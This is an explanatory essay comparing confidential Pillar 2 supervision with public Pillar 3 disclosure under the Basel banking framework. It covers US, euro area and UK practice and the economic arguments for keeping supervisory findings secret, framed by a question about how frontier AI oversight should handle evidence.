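# Confidential supervision and public disclosure in the Basel framework, and whether frontier AI oversight should divide its evidence the same way

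## The three pillars and what Basel says about secrecy

The Basel framework is the main set of international standards for regulating and supervising banks. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a standing group of central banks and bank supervisors, writes and revises the standards. The committee has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, according to *International organizations* by KNF, the Polish financial supervisor.

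The framework has three pillars. Pillar 1 sets minimum capital requirements for every bank by formula. Pillar 2 is the supervisor's review of an individual bank's risks, which may lead to extra requirements for that bank. Pillar 3 requires banks to publish standardised information about their capital and risks.

Pillars 2 and 3 are also two ways of collecting evidence about the same bank. Under Pillar 2, a supervisor reads internal documents, questions managers and reaches a conclusion, mostly in private. Under Pillar 3, the bank publishes figures in a common format and investors draw their own conclusions. Governments that oversee frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face a similar choice. They have to decide which evidence about these companies goes to an official or an outside tester in confidence and which goes to the public.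 Banking has had written rules on this since 2004.

### Standards without legal force

The Basel Committee says that it has no formal supranational authority, that its decisions have no legal force, and that it relies on its members' commitments. A Basel rule applies to a bank only once a legislature or regulator in the bank's own country has adopted it. According to the Committee's *Information sharing and cooperation* (2026), members have agreed to adopt the standards in full for their internationally active banks, and the Committee monitors whether they do. It does not monitor adoption of its guidelines or its descriptions of sound practice. The Core Principles for effective banking supervision, which are also part of the framework, apply to all banks in all countries.

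Sonbul Iskender, Seal and Carvalho (2026), in *Prudential Capital Requirements for Banks*, a technical note from the International Monetary Fund, trace the three pillars to Basel II, the Committee's 2004 revision of its original 1988 accord. The main requirement of the 1988 accord was capital of at least 8% of risk-weighted assets, a total in which a bank's riskier assets count for more. The accord sorted assets into broad categories with fixed weights, and over time critics complained that this missed much of what made one bank riskier than another. Basel II kept a formula as Pillar 1, added the supervisor's review as Pillar 2, and introduced disclosure requirements for internationally active banks as Pillar 3. The 2008 financial crisis came before countries had fully implemented Basel II. Basel III, the response to the crisis, required more and better-quality capital and kept the three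 pillars.

The Basel Committee's *Definitions and applications*, the opening chapter of the disclosure standard, gives the aim of Pillar 3 as market discipline, meaning pressure on a firm from investors, lenders and customers who react to what they know about its risks. Because this pressure depends on what they know, the Committee has banks publish the same key figures in the same form.

### The formula and the published figures

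Capital here means funding that can absorb losses. The best kind is common equity tier 1 (CET1), which is mainly shares and retained profit. The CET1 ratio is a bank's CET1 capital as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets. A bank with €8.9 billion of CET1 and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 8.9%.

Pillar 1 sets the minimum CET1 ratio at 4.5%. Two wider measures of capital, which also count certain bonds and similar instruments, have minimums of 6% (tier 1) and 8% (total capital). Banks must also hold a capital conservation buffer of 2.5% in CET1 on top of the minimum. Sonbul Iskender and colleagues explain that the Committee added the buffer because many banks kept paying dividends and bonuses during the crisis while making heavy losses. A bank may run the buffer down in bad times, but it then faces a capital distribution constraint. This limits dividends, bonuses and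 some bond coupons when the bank's capital falls below a set level, and investors care a good deal about where that level is.

Much of what market participants need is in the Pillar 3 report. The Basel Committee's *Overview of risk management, key prudential metrics and RWA* contains a one-page template, KM1, that every bank within the scope of the standard must complete each quarter. It shows the bank's capital, risk-weighted assets, CET1 ratio and applicable buffers, alongside the figures for the four previous quarters. The bank must publish the report with its financial statements, and at least one senior officer must attest in writing that staff prepared it under controls the board had agreed. A bank may delete an irrelevant row from a fixed template but may not renumber the remaining rows, so that analysts can compare banks.

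### How a Pillar 2 review runs

Pillar 1 uses formulas, so banks that report the same inputs get the same result. A bank that lends to thousands of businesses across a continent faces the same Pillar 1 charge for credit risk as one that lends the same amount, at the same risk weights, to property developers in one city. Pillar 1 also does not cover the losses a bank can suffer on its ordinary loans and deposits when interest rates move, or the effects of the business cycle. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory review process* assigns all of these to Pillar 2.

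The review begins with the bank's own assessment, called the internal capital adequacy assessment process. Management has to work out how much capital the bank needs for all its material risks, including those that can't be measured precisely, and show that its target is well founded. The process includes stress tests, such as estimating how a deep recession would affect the bank's loans, as well as a risk tolerance set by the board and an independent check of the whole process. If done honestly, it produces a list of the bank's weaknesses, compiled by the people who know them best.

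The supervisor then tests that work. Its staff can inspect the bank on site, study its returns off site, talk to its managers, read its auditors' findings and call for regular reports. Under Principle 1 of the Basel Committee's *The Core Principles and assessment criteria*, a supervisor should have the power to get full access to a bank's board, management, staff and records. Supervisors pay particular attention to methods and assumptions, because a small error there can change the final capital figure a lot. In the Committee's survey of its members, *Overview of Pillar 2 supervisory review practices and approaches* (2019), most supervisors reported that they also compare a bank's results with outside benchmarks. In one unnamed jurisdiction, supervisors score the bank's business model, governance, each material risk and capital from 1 (low risk) to 4 (high risk), and use the scores to decide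 what to do next.

Supervisors and the bank talk throughout. The Basel Committee describes an "active dialogue" meant to bring quick action when a deficiency is found, and warns supervisors against becoming the bank's managers. Supervisors talk to everyone from board members to ordinary staff, and many conclude with a letter that sets out what the bank must do, why, and by when.

That letter may contain an add-on, which is extra capital that a supervisor demands of one bank under Pillar 2. The supervisor can instead press for better risk management, tighter internal limits, larger provisions against bad loans or stronger controls, and the Basel Committee is firm that capital does not make up for fundamentally inadequate controls. The supervisor can also combine the two. *The Second Pillar*, the Committee's Basel II text on supervisory review, allows extra capital as a stopgap while a bank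 mends its systems, and the supervisor can lift it once the repairs have proved effective. An outsider who knows only the size of an add-on therefore cannot tell whether it reflects a concentrated loan book that the bank has no plans to change or a control failure that it is already fixing.

Some jurisdictions split the outcome in two. The European Union has a legally binding add-on, the Pillar 2 requirement (P2R), and a further, non-binding amount that supervisors expect a bank to hold, the Pillar 2 guidance (P2G). National and regional authorities devised this split. The Basel Committee noted in its survey that the framework does not define it, though it is common under various names. The binding part typically covers well-defined risks that are fairly easy to measure, while the non-binding part may cover ad hoc concerns.

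### What an outsider can work out

A hypothetical bank shows how much depends on who has which information. Its CET1 ratio is 8.9%. The minimum is 4.5% and the conservation buffer is 2.5%. After its review, the supervisor set an add-on of 1.2% and guidance of 1.0%, both to be held in CET1. For simplicity, the example assumes that no other buffers apply and that the bank has issued enough bonds and similar instruments to meet the wider capital minimums without drawing on its CET1.

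| What the outsider knows | CET1 ratio the bank should hold | Headroom at 8.9% |
|---|---|---|
| The general rules only | 4.5 + 2.5 = 7.0% | 1.9 points |
| The general rules and the add-on | 7.0 + 1.2 = 8.2% | 0.7 points |
| The general rules, the add-on and the guidance | 8.2 + 1.0 = 9.2% | a shortfall of 0.3 points |

With risk-weighted assets of €100 billion, these amount to a surplus of €1.9 billion, a surplus of €0.7 billion, and a shortfall of €0.3 billion. All three outsiders have the same accurate CET1 ratio but disagree about what to measure it against.

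If the bank then loses €1 billion, its ratio falls to about 7.9%. Because that is below 8.2%, a limit on distributions applies. An investor who knows only the general rules thinks the bank still has 0.9 points to spare, expects the usual dividend, and learns of the limit only when the bank announces it. The gap of 0.3 points against the guidance existed before the loss. It breached no binding requirement and triggered no automatic limit, but it means the supervisor had already judged the bank to have less capital than it should.

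The figures that Basel requires every bank to disclose support only the top row of the table. In template KM1, this bank would report a ratio of 8.9%, buffers of 2.5%, and 4.4% of CET1 left after the 4.5% minimum. Subtracting the buffers from the 4.4% leaves 1.9%. KM1 has no row for an add-on, and in the companion template OV1, which breaks down risk-weighted assets and the capital required against them, the Basel Committee explicitly instructs banks to leave out Pillar 2 requirements.

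### What the text asks supervisors to publish

The wording does not support reading this gap as a secrecy rule. The Basel Committee's main statement on openness in Pillar 2 is a single paragraph, SRP99.1 (SRP stands for "supervisory review process"), which is published on its website and has been in force since December 2019. The Committee begins by conceding that "the supervision of banks is not an exact science" and that discretion is therefore unavoidable. It then says who should learn what.

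Supervisors should publish the criteria they use to review banks' capital assessments. If a supervisor sets target ratios, trigger ratios or categories of capital above the minimum, it should also publish the factors it may consider in doing so. When an individual bank's requirement is above the minimum, the supervisor should explain to that bank which of its risk characteristics led to the requirement and what corrective action it must take.

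Under these duties, the Committee neither asks supervisors to publish the size of an individual bank's add-on nor tells them to withhold it. The Committee kept the same wording from paragraph 779 of Basel II when it rewrote the framework after the financial crisis, so the gap is not a recent drafting oversight.

The Committee mentions giving reasons only "to the bank", but this is weak evidence that it prefers privacy, because elsewhere in Pillar 2 it requires publication of a finding about a single bank. The passage, in the Basel Committee's *Credit risk*, concerns securitisation, in which a bank packages loans and sells the risk on them to investors. The bank then no longer needs capital against that risk. Sometimes the loans go bad and the bank rescues the investors without being contractually obliged to, for instance by buying the loans back above their market price. The Committee calls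 this implicit support. If a supervisor finds that a bank has provided it, the bank must hold capital against the whole pool of loans as if it had never sold them. It must also publicly disclose the finding and how much its capital charge rose as a result.

Here the supervisor's conclusion about a firm becomes public, but the evidence behind it, such as transaction records and examiners' notes, can stay confidential. The Committee's aim is partly to deter banks from rescuing investors. It also wants to correct what the market believes, because a bank that rescues investors once has signalled that it will do so again and that the risk never really left its books. The case is narrow, and the bank, not the supervisor, must make the disclosure. But the rule has existed since 2004, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Pillar 2 findings are confidential by nature.

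### What banks may leave out, and what countries may add

The disclosure standard lets a bank keep some of its own proprietary or confidential information secret in exceptional cases. Under paragraph DIS10.12 (DIS stands for "disclosure requirements"), in the version that takes effect on 1 January 2027, a bank may omit a required item if publishing it might reveal the bank's position or breach its legal obligations. The bank must then publish more general information on the same subject, state that it has omitted the item, and explain why.

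A reader of the report can therefore tell that something is missing, roughly what it concerns, and why the bank thinks it should be left out. The reader can't tell that the add-on in the invented example is missing, because template KM1 looks complete without it. DIS10.12 does not apply to the add-on, because it covers items that Pillar 3 requires, and Pillar 3 does not require the add-on unless a country chooses to ask for it.

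The request takes the form of a template in the Basel Committee's *Capital distribution constraints*, chapter DIS26, which the Committee introduced in December 2018 in *Pillar 3 disclosure requirements* (2018). A bank states its current CET1 ratio and the trigger, which is the CET1 ratio below which limits on distributions would apply. The trigger is the sum of the minimum, the buffers and any Pillar 2 requirement that the bank has to meet with CET1. The invented bank would report a trigger of 8.2% and a current ratio of 8.9%. An investor could see the true headroom of 0.7 points, and could also work out the add-on by subtracting the publicly known 7.0% from the trigger. In a simple case like this one, publishing the trigger also reveals the add-on, even though the template has no separate line for it.

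Banks complete the template once a year, but KM1 every quarter, so investors could wait months to see a change in the add-on. The template covers only Pillar 2 requirements, not non-binding guidance, so it would not show the shortfall of 0.3 points. The most important limit is that the template, which would close most of the gap, is mandatory only where national supervisors require it.

### Confidentiality between authorities

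The Committee writes most about secrecy when it discusses how authorities share information with each other. A bank with branches in ten countries has a home supervisor and several host supervisors, none of whom can see the whole bank without information from the others. Under Core Principle 3, a supervisor may give confidential information to another authority, at home or abroad, but must first take reasonable steps to establish that the recipient will keep it confidential and use it only for supervisory purposes.

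The Basel Committee also sets duties for the recipient. It may not pass the information to third parties without the permission of the supervisor that supplied it, and it should be able to refuse any demand for the information other than a court order or a mandate from a legislature. If the law compels it to disclose, it must promptly tell the supplier what it has to release and in what circumstances. The Committee's guidelines apply the same principle to inspections abroad. A host supervisor should be able to obtain an undertaking that, as far as the law allows, the visiting inspectors will not pass what they learn to third parties without its consent.

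These are real secrecy rules, and the strictest in the Basel texts discussed here. They protect the supervisor that supplied the information. A French authority that receives a Canadian assessment may not publish it on its own initiative. Nothing in Core Principle 3 stops the Canadian authority from publishing its own assessment of its own bank, or settles which information counts as confidential in the first place. National law does that. (Core Principle 28 covers the other channel, the information that banks themselves publish.)

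In the same guidelines, the Committee also reminds supervisors that they can get much useful information from published sources, including Pillar 3 reports.

Basel therefore sets rules for a private channel and a public one, and lets national authorities decide whether to make the add-on public. The Basel Committee's survey found that in 2019 most supervisors did not generally publish their bank-specific Pillar 2 capital expectations, and most did not allow banks to publish them either. A few jurisdictions let each bank decide, but once one bank disclosed its figure, others tended to follow under market pressure. Binding amounts were more likely to be disclosed than non-binding ones, partly because they help determine the point at which dividends stop.

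## What bank supervisors publish and withhold in three jurisdictions

Basel lets each jurisdiction decide whether the public learns the size of a bank's add-on, and the United States, the euro area and the United Kingdom have decided differently. In the United States, three federal agencies do most of the supervising: the Federal Reserve; the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks; and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many state-chartered banks. The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, known as significant institutions. The British supervisor is the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England.

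The table gives the position in October 2026. "Confidential" means that investors and customers do not normally see the item.

| Item | United States | Euro area | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| General criteria | Public | Public | Public |
| Binding add-on | No exact equivalent; the stress capital buffer of each large bank is public | Public, bank by bank | Public, as part of the total capital requirement |
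| Non-binding guidance | No formal equivalent; informal expectations are confidential | Confidential, unless it counts as inside information | Confidential (the "PRA buffer") |
| Supervisory rating | Confidential (CAMELS) | Confidential | Confidential |
| Examination report | Confidential | Confidential | Confidential |
| Formal enforcement order | Public once final | Penalties usually public; most other measures confidential | Penalties usually public; most other measures confidential |
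| Stress-test result | Public for each large bank | Public for each large bank | Public for each large bank |

All three jurisdictions publish their general criteria, and none publishes ratings or examination reports. They differ mainly on whether to publish the capital add-on. Even where their practices match, the legal rules behind them differ considerably.

### Secrecy by default in the United States

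Confidential supervisory information is the American legal term for what a bank supervisor makes or obtains in supervision and may not freely disclose. The rules on it are in title 12 of the Code of Federal Regulations, in part 261 for the Federal Reserve, part 4 for the OCC and part 309 for the FDIC. All three define it broadly. Part 261 covers whatever the Federal Reserve creates or obtains in its supervisory, investigative and enforcement work, plus anything derived from it. The OCC's current category includes examination reports, supervisory correspondence and information related to enforcement actions, according to a proposal to change the rules (OCC 2026). The FDIC's also includes supervisory ratings and a bank's internal documents about supervisory matters, according to Mondaq's *FDIC Moves To Modernize Confidential Information Disclosure Rules*.

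The rules bind the bank as well as its examiners. A national bank cannot show investors even an excellent examination report unless the OCC agrees or one of a few exceptions applies. A bank supervised by the FDIC must apply in writing and show good cause before sharing such material with an outsider, and the FDIC takes up to 20 working days to reply. Anyone who discloses without permission also appears to risk criminal penalties under the current OCC rule.

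A journalist cannot obtain this information through a records request. The Freedom of Information Act gives the public a right to federal records, but its eighth exemption lets agencies withhold information in, or related to, examination, operating and condition reports on financial institutions.

The agencies are especially strict about keeping the supervisory rating, CAMELS, confidential. The name stands for capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. As Manatt's *FFIEC Proposes Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* explains, examiners score each component from 1 (strongest) to 5 (weakest) and give the bank a composite score on the same scale. The composite affects which strategic moves a bank can make, but its shareholders never officially learn it. The same confidentiality applies to more than 8,500 institutions, from the smallest credit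 unions to global banks, according to Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026).

The CAMELS rating scale is public, but only a bank and its supervisors know the bank's rating. In May 2026 the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, through which the agencies coordinate their examinations, proposed the first major revision of the scale since 1996. It published the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and asked for comments (FFIEC, 2026), so anyone can dispute the criteria for a rating of 3.

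Formal enforcement, which is used in the worst cases, is the big exception. A federal statute, 12 U.S.C. 1818(u), requires the agencies to publish their final orders against banks. For example, an OCC consent order, a settlement in which a bank agrees to specified remedies, becomes public once both the OCC and the bank have signed it. Until then it is confidential and the bank may not release it. The examination report that led to the order stays confidential even after the order is published, so the public sees little of the evidence. Informal enforcement actions, in which a bank promises to fix problems without a formal order, also stay confidential.

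The United States is much more open with raw data than the euro area. Every federally insured bank files a public quarterly return, the Consolidated Report of Condition and Income or "call report". *Bank transparency and market efficiency*, an ECB working paper by Beyer and Dautović, points out that the ECB does not release the equivalent returns for individual banks because it regards them as confidential and commercially sensitive. An analyst can download the accounts of a small bank in Nebraska in a standard format but cannot find out what its examiner thinks of it. For a large bank in Frankfurt, the supervisor publishes the bank's binding capital requirement but keeps the returns private.

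### The stress capital buffer

Large American banks do have individual published capital requirements, which come from the annual stress test. The test estimates each bank's losses, revenues, expenses and resulting capital under hypothetical economic conditions, including a severe recession (Federal Reserve, 2026). The result helps to set the bank's stress capital buffer, which replaces the flat 2.5% conservation buffer and cannot be smaller than it.

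A large bank's CET1 capital requirement is the sum of a 4.5% minimum, a stress capital buffer and, for the largest and most complex banks, a surcharge (ABA Banking Journal, *Federal Reserve announces final individual capital requirements for large banks*, 2024). A bank with a 3.2% buffer and a 1.5% surcharge therefore needs a CET1 ratio of 9.2%. The Federal Reserve (2025) announced the final requirements for large banks in August, to take effect on 1 October.

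The stress capital buffer is the closest American counterpart to a published add-on, but it provides a different kind of evidence. It comes mainly from a model that the Federal Reserve runs on the bank's data, while the European add-on also reflects supervisors' views of the bank's governance, risk management and business model. American examiners record doubts about the competence of a bank's managers in its CAMELS rating, which is confidential. An American agency can also demand extra capital from one bank in a formal order, and the demand becomes public with the order.

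### American proposals of 2025 and 2026

The FDIC proposed loosening its secrecy rules in June 2026, and the OCC proposed loosening its own in August. *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026), a memorandum by the law firm Simpson Thacher, says the changes would be the most significant to the two agencies' regimes in decades if adopted. The OCC's comment period ran until 5 October 2026, and the existing rules still apply.

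The OCC concedes that its current framework puts too much weight on confidentiality and hinders accountability by limiting what the public can learn about supervision. The remedy it proposes mostly helps banks. A bank could share confidential supervisory information without prior approval with six groups:

- its affiliates
- certain service providers
- a candidate for a senior executive post
- a possible merger partner
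- that partner's American lawyers and consultants
- non-profit bodies and trade associations

Most recipients would have to sign confidentiality agreements, and the bank could show its supervisory file to only a few possible merger partners. Investors, depositors and researchers are not among the permitted recipients. Trade associations could collect the information for up to three months at a time, to compile anonymised totals or to lobby for their members. According to Mondaq's *OCC Follows FDIC In Proposing More Practical Rules*, both proposals assume that the information should stay protected from public disclosure.

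Under one part of the plan, the OCC would allow confidential supervisory information to be released in response to records requests after 25 years. That would help historians and perhaps critics of the agency, but it is far too late for anyone deciding whether to lend to a bank.

The OCC would also change what counts as secret. The OCC's copy of a bank's business plan would be confidential supervisory information, but the bank's own original would not. This would keep a bank's ordinary documents from becoming secret just because an examiner had asked for them. Simpson Thacher doubts that the rule would settle harder cases, such as an internal bank memo about a compliance problem that examiners have raised.

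The Federal Reserve last updated its rules in 2020. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, said in January 2026 that it was reviewing them, partly to help banks coordinate against fraud, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Bowman* (2026). By mid-August, the other two agencies had issued proposals but the Fed had not.

Another change made some evidence more private. In April 2025 the OCC told Congress that an intruder had accessed staff and executive email accounts containing highly sensitive information about the condition of banks. In July 2026 the three agencies issued a joint statement on information such as network diagrams and known weaknesses in a bank's technology controls. Mondaq's *Banking Agencies Coordinate Handling Of Highly Sensitive Examination Information* describes the arrangement. A bank can flag a document as highly sensitive, and examiners may then read it on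 site or on the bank's own systems, or accept a redacted version, so that the agency does not hold the full document. The bank cannot refuse access, and examiners can still keep a copy if they decide they need one and a superior approves. According to the FDIC, the agencies have also promised to tell affected banks about a material breach within 72 hours of discovering it, unless the law restricts them.

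The Federal Reserve has moved furthest towards openness on its stress-test method. An October staff memo (Federal Reserve, 2025) describes a plan to publish each model's equations, variables and coefficients and to invite comments on them. The Board formally proposed this the following month in the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), which also covers the scenarios. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) froze the existing stress capital buffers until 2027 so that it could calculate the next ones with models that take public comments into account. Each bank's results were already public, and the proposal would let banks, or anyone else with the right data, check how the Federal Reserve had reached them.

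### How the add-on became public in the euro area

EU banking law binds supervisors to professional secrecy, and Beyer and Dautović report that national confidentiality rules also limited what supervisors could release. As a result, the share of banks that disclosed their P2R, the binding add-on, initially varied widely from country to country.

By January 2020, 69% of the 120 significant institutions had published their P2R. Some did so voluntarily, and others because securities law required it. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation requires a company with listed securities to announce inside information, meaning unpublished facts likely to move the price. Beyer and Dautović cite an argument by Resti (2018) that the P2R, a binding add-on, meets this definition, so that a listed bank must disclose it even if the news harms the bank. A national bank in the United States, by contrast, needs its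 supervisor's permission to publish any supervisory finding.

In January 2020 the ECB published P2R figures bank by bank for the first time, leaving only eight significant institutions without a public figure. Some of the eight had only just come under the ECB's direct supervision and had no decision from the 2019 review. The ECB signed the decisions for the others later in 2020. The EU's revised Capital Requirements Regulation (CRR2) has required disclosure since June 2021, and by January 2024 every bank under the ECB's direct supervision was disclosing its P2R.

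The ECB therefore published the banks' figures about a year and a half before the law required disclosure. Roughly two-thirds of the 120 banks had already disclosed theirs, where a diligent investor could find them, so the ECB's publication added new information only about the rest.

The P2R figure is published without most of the reasons for it. According to Beyer and Dautović, a P2R can reflect weaknesses in the business model, internal governance, risk management, capital, or liquidity and funding. The ECB's letter explaining its decision to the bank is confidential, as are the scores behind the decision and the reports of on-site inspections. The ECB does publish a general account of how it conducts its reviews.

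Banks still need not disclose Pillar 2 guidance (P2G) in their Pillar 3 reports, because the 2021 duty covers requirements and P2G is not one. The ECB publishes an average P2G across the banks it supervises but no figures for named banks.

P2G is ordinarily confidential, but securities law may require a listed bank to announce it if it is inside information. The test is whether investors would be likely to act on the information, regardless of whether the supervisor calls the number a requirement or guidance. In guidelines issued in 2022, the European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator, accepted that P2G may qualify, for instance when a bank would need to raise capital to meet it. The law lets a bank delay an announcement in some circumstances to protect financial stability. If the hypothetical bank from the previous section, with a CET1 ratio 0.3 points below its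 guidance, had listed shares, it would have to take legal advice on whether to announce its guidance.

The ECB normally publishes the penalties it imposes on banks, but it can withhold a bank's name or delay publication if disclosure would threaten financial stability or cause disproportionate harm. Most of its other demands, such as an instruction to repair a bank's controls, are confidential. Stress-test results are more open. The European Banking Authority, an EU agency, publishes detailed results for the largest banks, and the ECB publishes less detailed results for the other banks it tests.

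### The United Kingdom and the total capital requirement

The PRA also splits the extra capital it asks banks to hold into a binding part, called Pillar 2A, and a non-binding part, called the PRA buffer. Much like P2G, the buffer lets a bank absorb losses in a downturn without breaching its requirements.

On 12 July 2017 the PRA proposed a "general expectation" that banks would disclose their total capital requirement, the sum of the Pillar 1 minimum and Pillar 2A. The trade publication Risk.net reported in *PRA’s tough line on Pillar 2 disclosure divides lenders* that the PRA wanted a level playing field between banks, while market participants doubted that the plan would bring much uniformity or transparency. The PRA confirmed the expectation at the end of that year.

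If the hypothetical bank were British, it would publish a total capital requirement of 9.2%, and a reader could subtract the standard 8% to get its add-on of 1.2%. The reader would not learn how the PRA had divided the 1.2% between, say, interest-rate risk and a concentrated loan book. The PRA publishes the methods it uses to set these amounts but not its calculations for individual banks.

The PRA still requires banks to keep the PRA buffer confidential, so an investor in the hypothetical bank would not learn of its shortfall. The PRA also places each bank in one of five stages according to how close the bank seems to failure, and it does not routinely disclose the stage.

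British and American secrecy law differ in who can agree to disclosure. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 prohibits the regulator from disclosing confidential information it has received about a firm, but the prohibition doesn't apply if the people who supplied the information and those it concerns agree to its release. The bank can therefore often waive the protection. American rules treat confidential supervisory information as the agency's to release, though the OCC proposed in 2026 to narrow this by claiming as its property only the information in its own possession. The PRA's ban on disclosing the buffer is a separate restriction that protects a number the PRA itself produced.

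The PRA usually publishes formal penalties in a final notice, which names the firm and gives the PRA's reasons. It can withhold details if publishing them would be unfair to the firm or endanger its safety and soundness. The Bank of England publishes each bank's results from its regular stress tests of the major lenders.

The latest British change requires banks subject to capital distribution constraints, which can stop dividends, to make a new qualitative disclosure. According to A&O Shearman's *UK PRA policy statement on Pillar 3 disclosures* (2026), this is meant to help investors better judge how the restrictions are likely to affect them. The PRA published the policy statement, PS11/26, on 26 March 2026, after a consultation the previous July, and made no substantive changes to its draft. The rules take effect on 1 January 2027, and the first disclosures will cover the period ending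 31 December 2026.

A British investor can already use the total capital requirement and the published buffers to estimate the CET1 ratio at which the limits begin, so an explanation in words may be the more useful addition. PS11/26 also introduces standard templates for the debt and capital that could absorb losses if a bank failed, and a statement of the basis on which each bank produces its Pillar 3 report. None of the changes A&O Shearman lists would reveal the PRA buffer.

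### What has crossed the line

American enforcement orders became public first, in 1989, when Congress required the agencies to publish them during the collapse of hundreds of savings institutions. Stress-test results followed in the financial crisis, when the Federal Reserve and the other agencies published results for 19 large American banks in May 2009. European authorities released bank-by-bank results in 2010, and the Bank of England did so in 2014. The binding capital add-on became public in the United Kingdom from 2017 and throughout the euro area between 2020 and 2024.

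Ratings and examination reports remain confidential in all three jurisdictions, as does guidance, except where European securities law leaves room for disclosure. The American proposals would let more people read the reports in private but would not make them public.

The published items all have legal consequences that can affect investors. A final order binds the bank, and the add-on and the stress capital buffer both help to determine when it must cut its dividend. A poor CAMELS rating can also have such consequences, by restricting a bank's plans and raising what it pays for deposit insurance, but the ratings have remained secret since the agencies adopted the system in 1979.

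Suppose a medium-sized lender in Ohio, too small for the Federal Reserve's stress test, has a CAMELS rating of 4 but has not yet received a formal order. Its investors can read its call reports and financial statements, but they can learn nothing official about the rating. If the same lender were in Spain and under the ECB's direct supervision, its investors could look up its P2R on the ECB's website and see that the supervisor required more capital from it than from its rivals.

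## The case for keeping supervisory findings confidential

Investors in the Ohio lender would like to know about its rating of 4, but defenders of confidentiality argue that telling them could leave the bank, its customers and even the investors worse off.

This claim is surprising because accurate information should never hurt one person making one decision. The statistician David Blackwell proved a version of this in 1951. Goldstein and Sapra (2013), in *Should Banks’ Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, a survey of the economic theory, explain why his proof does not apply to banks. Blackwell assumed a single decision-maker and facts that stay the same whatever she learns. A bank has many creditors who watch each other, and its managers behave differently when they know outsiders will see the test results.

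Goldstein and Sapra set aside banks' frequent objection that publication would reveal their business secrets to rivals. They reason that competitors gain what the bank loses, so society as a whole may lose little or nothing. If they are right, commercial sensitivity, which is one of the ECB's reasons for withholding individual banks' returns, is a weak reason on its own.

### A bad verdict can start the run it warns of

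A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and makes loans that run for decades. If many depositors withdraw their money at once, it has to sell loans quickly at poor prices, and the losses can bankrupt a bank that would otherwise have repaid everyone. A depositor who thinks the bank is sound may still be wise to withdraw if she expects the others to.

A published rating of 4 gives her news about the bank's loans. It also lets her know what every other depositor has just read. Goldstein and Sapra analyse this with a 2002 model by the economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin. Each creditor has some private information about the bank, with precision β, and everyone sees the same public information, with precision α. (Precision is one divided by the variance of the error, so a higher number means better information.) A number r, between 0 and 1, measures how much creditors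 want to act like each other. The weight a creditor puts on her private information is then

β(1 − r) / (β(1 − r) + α)

and the rest goes on the public information. When r is zero, the weights match the quality of the information. As r rises, creditors rely more and more on the public information, however poor it is.

Suppose that r, the weight each creditor puts on matching the others, is 0.8, that private information has a precision of 1, and that the supervisor publishes an unbiased but rough finding with a precision of 0.1. Creditors who cared only about accuracy would give the finding a weight of 9%, but these creditors give it 33%, and the average squared error of their decisions rises from 1.00 to 1.56. Publication reduces the error only if the finding's precision is above 0.6, and a precision of 1 would cut it to 0.72. The Basel Committee itself acknowledges that supervision is not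 an exact science, so supervisors can't assume that their findings are precise enough.

Some evidence of this over-reaction comes from outside bank supervision. Until 1998, Argentina's public credit registry gave lenders information only about borrowers who owed more than $200,000. Goldstein and Sapra describe a study by Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini of the registry's announcement that it would add 540,000 smaller borrowers. Lenders who already had bad private information about a borrower learned nothing new from the announcement, yet they cut credit to that borrower, presumably because they expected other lenders to do the same once the information was out.

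The danger is greatest for a bank with short-term funding, assets that are hard to sell and many small creditors. The result also assumes that society gains nothing from creditors acting alike. Later work found that noisy public information can be useful when society does benefit from people acting alike, but Goldstein and Sapra think the original assumption fits banks because a panic benefits nobody.

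The best reply to this case is that secrecy does not always prevent runs. If creditors cannot tell banks apart, they judge each one by what they think of the whole system. In good times they leave every bank alone, but in bad times they may run on all of them, including the sound ones. In a model by Bouvard, Chaigneau and De Motta, which Goldstein and Sapra also discuss, publishing bank-by-bank results causes some runs in good times and prevents some in bad times. Chaigneau therefore recommends, in Smith School of Business' *Stress Tests When Is Full Disclosure Too Much Information*, withholding details about individual banks while the economy is healthy and releasing them when the system is in trouble.

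A supervisor can also announce the remedy together with the bad news. When the American agencies published the results of their 2009 stress tests, the government had already promised capital to any bank that could not raise it privately. A creditor who reads that a bank is short of capital but will get it next month has much less reason to withdraw money than one who reads only about the shortfall.

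### Banks may volunteer less

A supervisor cannot see everything in a bank and depends partly on what the bank tells it. Prescott (2008), in *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?*, argues that publishing examination results makes the information harder to collect. Prescott and Slivinski (2009), in *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure*, explain why. A bank that admits to a problem always has to deal with its supervisor, and if the supervisor publishes, the bank also faces the market's reaction. A healthy bank has little to fear from that reaction, but a weak one may keep quiet, so the supervisor loses information about the banks it most needs to know about.

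Publishing supervisory findings could lead banks to hide losses. In a hypothetical example, a bank finds a loss that its supervisor doesn't know about. Reporting it would cost the bank €10 million in extra work and restrictions. If the bank hides it, examiners have a 25% chance of finding it, and the bank would then pay the same €10 million plus a €60 million penalty. Hiding the loss has an expected cost of €17.5 million, so the bank reports it. Now suppose the supervisor publishes what it learns, whether from the bank or its examiners, and the market's reaction costs the bank another €20 million. Reporting now costs €30 million and hiding has an expected cost of €22.5 million, so the bank hides the loss. To make reporting less expensive than hiding again without raising the penalty, the supervisor would need more examiners to bring its chance of finding the loss above one in three.

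Prescott's argument also explains why American law stops banks from publishing their own ratings. If banks could choose, those rated 1 would announce it, and investors would think less of the banks that stayed silent. Banks rated 2 would then want to announce theirs, and so on down the scale until only the worst stayed silent. Voluntary disclosure therefore has much the same effect as compulsory disclosure, as long as banks can't fake a rating. The Basel Committee's survey found a similar pattern with capital requirements.

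The argument for confidentiality covers routine examinations, which are meant to help the supervisor protect the taxpayers who back deposit insurance. Prescott and Slivinski accept that it does not apply to the 2009 stress test. That test was meant to reassure investors, which a secret result could not do.

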